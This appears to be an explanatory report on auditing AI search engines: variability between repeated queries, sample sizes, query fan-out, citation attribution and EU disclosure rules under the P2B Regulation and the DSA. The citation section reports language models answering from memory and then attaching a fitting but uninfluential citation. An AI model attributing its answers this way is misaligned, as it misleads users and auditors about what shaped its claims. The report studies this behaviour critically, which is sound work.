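Search results can depend on who is asking, where they are and what device they use. To test the effect of location, an auditor sends the same query from two places at the same time and keeps everything else the same. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) describes scripts that logged in to separate Google and Microsoft accounts and saved the first page of results for each query. The scripts waited 11 minutes between searches because one search can otherwise influence the next. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of search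 results on the Israel-Palestine conflict, calls this a carry-over effect.

Two identical searches can also give different results, so auditors need a baseline. They often measure overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages that two lists share divided by the number of different pages in both:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two lists of ten pages that share five contain 15 different pages, so J is 5/15, or 0.33.

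In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how much Google's ordinary results vary between identical searches. They ran 100 queries twice at the same moment for each combination of two cities and two types of device. Identical searches had an average similarity of 0.78. Changing the city lowered it to 0.76, and changing the device lowered it to 0.69. Without the repeated searches, an auditor comparing the two cities might have attributed the full 0.24 difference from perfect similarity to location, which accounted for only 0.02.

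Most large audits collect results automatically, so they may not show what real users see. Grossman and colleagues searched by hand in a signed-in browser and compared the results with those from SerpApi, a commercial collection service. The manual and automated lists resembled each other about as much as two automated lists did.

### Audits of Google and Baidu

In their main test, Grossman and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025. They compared the first page of ordinary results, the sources in the AI Overview and the sources used by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google chatbot model, with search switched on. The average similarity was 0.18 between the ordinary results and the overviews, 0.16 between the ordinary results and Gemini, and 0.11 between the overviews and Gemini. These figures are too far below the baseline to be explained by random variation.

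For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches for trending queries over 40 days, using a fresh browser profile each time. They collected 7,583 overviews, and 29.8% of the cited sites were not on the first page of results. They also had a language model check 98,020 factual claims from the overviews against the cited pages. It found that 11.0% lacked consistent support, mostly because no cited page mentioned them. But the model couldn't read social media or video pages. If those pages supported every such claim they might have covered, the share would fall to about 5.3%.

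*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) sent 500 English queries and their Chinese translations to both search engines in June and July 2026. Google produced an AI overview for about 97% of queries in either language, while Baidu did so for 82% in Chinese and 4% in English. In Baidu's Chinese overviews, a single site supplied 27.1% of the sources shown, compared with 6.6% in Google's. The two sets of sites had a similarity of only 0.03, yet the answers were fairly close in meaning. The researchers ran each query only once per setting, so the study has no baseline for random variation. They also searched from Milan, so the results may not match what users in China see.

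Such results depend heavily on which queries are chosen. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the trending queries in Xu and colleagues' study, 51.5% of a sample of real searches in Grossman and colleagues' study, and nearly all of the queries in the Baidu comparison. Date or location may explain some of this difference, but within Xu and colleagues' study, questions triggered an overview 64.7% of the time and other queries only 9.5%.

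The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries for *The Rise of AI Search* and found that AI search used significantly more low-credibility sources than traditional search. Xu and colleagues found that sites cited in overviews had an average credibility score of 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.61 for the full first page of results. But when they counted only the top three ordinary results, which users are more likely to read, those results were slightly more credible than the sites cited in overviews.

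### Answers that change from run to run

AI search results vary more than ordinary search results when the same query is repeated. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) sent 32 German questions about shopping, telecoms and property to four AI services up to ten times each. The table compares the sources cited in runs at most a day apart with Grossman and colleagues' results for simultaneous runs. The two studies used different queries, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

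| System | Study | Average similarity between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Google, ordinary results | Grossman and colleagues | 0.78 |
| Google AI Overviews | Grossman and colleagues | 0.66 |
| Gemini | Grossman and colleagues | 0.46 |
| Gemini | Schulte and colleagues | 0.51 |
| Google AI Mode | Schulte and colleagues | 0.32 |
| Perplexity | Schulte and colleagues | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT | Schulte and colleagues | 0.23 |

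Schulte and colleagues also ran the questions daily for about six weeks. Answers from consecutive days shared about as many sources as answers from the same day, so most of the daily change was probably random rather than a response to new pages or software updates.

*Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026), which covers Google and Baidu searches in 12 countries, reports less variation, with repeated queries often producing identical responses within a country. One possible reason is that a service stores and reuses answers, which would make it look more stable than it is.

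An auditor who asks each question once a day can't tell random omission from a real change in sources. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, prove this with a simple model. Suppose one engine always keeps a page among its possible sources and cites it in 60% of answers. Another engine drops the page on a random 20% of days and cites it in 75% of answers on the other days. Asked once a day, both cite the page 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). If the auditor asks twice on the same day, a page cited in the first answer reappears in the next 60% of the time with the engine that always keeps it, and 75% of the time with the engine that sometimes drops it. An audit of change over time therefore needs at least two runs on each occasion.

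The researchers run a company that sells measurements of AI search visibility, so they have an interest in recommending more measurement. But the proof doesn't depend on their data, and they report that one of their studies failed partly because of the days they chose.

### How many queries an audit needs

Random variation also makes a real difference harder to detect. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an engine cites a certain newspaper more often for users in Texas than in New Jersey, and sends each query once from each state. In reality, being in Texas adds the newspaper to the answers for 5% of queries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

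$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

queries, where σ² is the variance of the difference between the two states from query to query. If the engine always gives the same answer in the same place, the results differ only for the 5% of queries that location affects. The variance is then 0.05 − 0.05², or 0.0475, and the auditor needs 149 queries.

Now suppose that for another 20% of queries, the engine cites the newspaper at random in half of its answers, wherever the user is. The two states will disagree on half of these queries by chance, which adds 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10, to the variance. The auditor now needs 463 queries, three times as many as before, to detect an effect of the same size.

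Running every query five times in each state and averaging the results would reduce the number of queries needed to 212, but it would take 2,120 searches instead of 926. Once an auditor knows how much an engine's results vary, it is better to use a limited number of searches on new queries than on repeating old ones.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) reports that in 200 answers about running gear from OpenAI's search service, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World about 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%). If the two estimates are roughly independent, the margin of error on the 3.5-point gap is about 4 points, so a marketing report that named Tom's Guide the leading source would overstate the evidence.

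Running more queries doesn't remove errors that affect all of them at once, such as those caused by a software update on one day of the audit. Mehri and colleagues simulated audits in which each day had its own effect on every query, then calculated 95% confidence intervals that ignored those effects. The intervals contained the true value 76% of the time with 25 queries but only 16% of the time with 1,600, because they had become narrower without becoming more accurate.

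### Searches the user never typed

An auditor controls the question but may not control the search. Google states that AI Overviews and AI Mode may use "query fan-out", which means running several related searches for one question. If Q is a possible set of these searches and h(Q) is the chance that the answer cites a given page after running them, the page's overall chance of a citation is

$$\theta=\sum_Q P(Q)\,h(Q)$$

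Suppose the question is "Which running shoes should I buy?" The engine searches for reviews 70% of the time, and when it does, it cites a particular review site in 80% of answers. The other 30% of the time, it searches for prices and cites the site in 10% of answers. The site's overall citation rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. If the engine starts searching for reviews only 40% of the time, the rate drops to 38%, even though the site's rank in each search hasn't changed. An outsider would see only the drop and might wrongly conclude that the engine had demoted the site.

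Some services reveal some of the searches they run. Mehri and colleagues collected 179 responses from Gemini's developer interface with search switched on. Of these, 108 showed no search queries, and most of the others showed two. Of 90 ChatGPT responses that listed their searches, 85 listed only one. These lists may be incomplete, because ChatGPT also cited many pages absent from the search results it displayed.

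### Citations and what shaped the answer

A citation may not identify the source of a claim. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) explains that a model can write an answer it already knows, then search the retrieved passages for one that fits and cite it. The citation is correct in that the passage supports the claim, but the model would have written the same thing without the passage.

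Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory rather than from the passages they are given. They changed a fact, such as a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages, then asked the question again. A model answering from memory should give the original date instead of the changed one. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable answers came from memory. The four largest models attached a citation to at least 89% of those answers.

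These rates come from small, older models and depend on the test. With Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.5% when the false date was a few years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off, presumably because the larger error gave the model more reason to distrust the passage. The study still shows why checking whether a citation supports a claim, as Xu and colleagues did, can't establish that the cited page influenced the answer.

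Pages can also influence an answer without being cited. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared search logs with the citations in about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's models typically listed ten relevant pages in their logs and cited five. OpenAI's GPT-4o models typically listed two and cited two, but 7% of their citations led to pages missing from their own logs. The researchers therefore suspect that OpenAI removed pages that the model had read but not cited.

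Even a field called "search results" may not record what the engine retrieved. In July 2026, Mehri and colleagues found that only 5 of the 604 web addresses ChatGPT credited were among the 1,481 search results it exposed. In Perplexity's developer interface, the list of search results was identical to the list of citations in all 77 responses. The researchers had to withdraw a planned study that treated the Perplexity list as a record of retrieval.

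Unlike other auditors, site owners can check their server logs to see whether an AI service fetched a page shortly before an answer appeared. The logs don't record whether the model used the page. Some services also answer from stored copies, in which case there is no fetch to log at that time.

### Retrieval or answer writing?

The audits don't support attributing all of these differences to semantic ranking. Google's ordinary results already use learned models such as RankBrain and DeepRank, so comparing them with AI Overviews does not compare keyword search with semantic search. Two ordinary search engines can also differ a lot. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's ordinary results agreed less with Bing's than with Google's own AI Overviews.

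Variation between runs is also weak evidence about semantic retrieval. With a fixed model, index and query, an exact embedding search returns the same ranking every time. The variation more likely comes from the language model that rewrites the query or writes the answer, or from servers that hold slightly different versions of the index. Such differences between servers could affect a BM25 engine too.

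Changes in wording are harder to attribute. Grossman and colleagues made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's". They measured the effect with rank-biased overlap, which resembles Jaccard similarity but gives more weight to the top results.

| System | Same query twice | Query with a trivial edit |
|---|---|---|
| Google, ordinary results | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Google AI Overviews | 0.69 | 0.49 |
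| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The edits affected AI Overviews most, even though people expect AI search to be less sensitive to wording. The researchers suggest that the small language model behind the overviews may give keywords too much weight. But Nachimovsky and Raiber's contests showed similar sensitivity in a BERT ranker that generated no answers, so the retrieval stage could also be responsible.

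Some of the cited sites were missing from Google's first page, and Xu and colleagues conclude that AI Overviews select sources differently from the ordinary ranking. There may also be other reasons. The researchers collected only the first page, so a site in twelfth place counted as missing, and query fan-out could have found other sites through searches they never ran. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that generative engines also used sources from outside Google's top 100, so the first-page limit does not fully explain the missing sites.

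An experimenter can separate retrieval from writing by giving a model a fixed set of documents and asking it the same question repeatedly. Any change in the citations must then come from the writing stage. This is easy with an open RAG system, but for a live service, the operator would have to provide the retrieved documents.

### What EU law makes search engines disclose

European law requires search engines to disclose some information that audits can't uncover. Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since 2020, requires them to publish a plain-language description of the main parameters that determine ranking and the relative importance of each. If site owners can pay the engine to influence their rank, the description must explain how. But search engines don't have to publish their algorithms, or details that would help people deceive consumers by manipulating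 the results.

This rule may soon disappear because the European Commission proposed in 2025 to repeal the regulation as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission argues that the newer Digital Services Act (DSA) has made large parts of the regulation redundant, according to ProMarket's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council and Parliament were still negotiating the package in mid-June 2026 (Renaissance Numérique, 2026), and MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus Legislative Tracker* listed it as a proposal on July 24. Article 5 continues to apply unless lawmakers adopt the repeal.

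The DSA may not fully replace it. The DSA's rule on main parameters, Article 27, covers recommender systems on online platforms, which the act defines separately from search engines. The act's strictest duties apply only to services that the Commission designates for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce risks to society, such as harm to public health or elections, and pay for a yearly independent audit. They must also give approved researchers access to data for studying those risks.

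Google Search and Bing have been designated under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) since 2023. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine on August 31, 2026. Its search function has 159.1 million users, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). AI search tools with too few users to be designated are exempt from these duties.

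The designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the part that generates conversational replies, according to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026). These parts are hard to separate in practice because the language model may decide whether to search, rewrite the question and select what to use from the results. Strauss and colleagues found no sign of a search in 24% of GPT-4o's answers in search mode. It's unclear whether a risk assessment of ChatGPT's search function should include such answers.

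Data access could fill some gaps in outside audits, because researchers could request the rewritten queries and the documents that a service retrieved but didn't cite. But a request must concern a risk to society, and a company can ask the regulator to change the request if the data would expose trade secrets. A shop owner who wants to know why an AI service stopped recommending the shop has no right to the data.

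### Does a list of parameters still inform anyone?

For a BM25 engine, a short list of parameters could be almost complete, and page authors could use it to predict the effect of most edits, even without the exact settings. For an embedding model, the equivalent entry might be "similarity of meaning between the page and the query". That would be accurate, but it wouldn't help an author choose between two sentences, and the operator couldn't say much more without running the model.

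A list can still show what information a learned ranking uses. Site owners care whether an engine uses clicks, location, payment or the reputation of the whole site, and an operator can disclose this without being able to explain any individual score.

Auditors can also check search companies' public statements. Google lets sites block Gemini from using their pages and says that this doesn't affect their ranking in Search or whether AI Overviews can use their pages. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely than ordinary results to include sites that block Gemini, even after accounting for the sites' popularity and subject. The blocking may not be the cause, since publishers who choose it could differ in other ways, but regulators can ask Google to explain the finding.

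For AI search, records of individual answers would be more useful than a general list. Strauss and colleagues recommend a standard log of every query, retrieved page and citation. Xu and colleagues call for interfaces designed for independent auditors, since their 40-day study took a lot of engineering work. Operators could also publish the dates of model changes, so auditors could tell the effects of an update from random variation. These measures would show at which stage a page dropped out, but not why an embedding model ranks one page above another.

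### Was keyword search ever open?

Sceptics can reasonably object that commercial keyword search was never open to outsiders either. Google kept its signals and curves secret, so researchers had to build scripted accounts to study the results. On this view, semantic ranking is harder for a company's own engineers to understand but changes little for everyone else.

The objection is largely right about the ranking rule, but outsiders have lost other information. An ordinary results page lists competing pages in order, so authors can see which ones rank above theirs, and the student contests showed how much authors can learn from that. Google's free Search Console also gives site owners data on how their pages perform in search. Schulte and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that AI providers offered no equivalent.

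An AI answer shows only a few sources, and the selection may change the next time someone asks the same question. A site owner whose page disappears from the answer can't easily tell whether the service stopped retrieving it, retrieved it without citing it, or left it out by chance. Repeating the question can rule out chance, but three tries are not enough. Mehri and colleagues calculate that a page missing from three answers in a row could still appear in as many as 63% of answers to that question.
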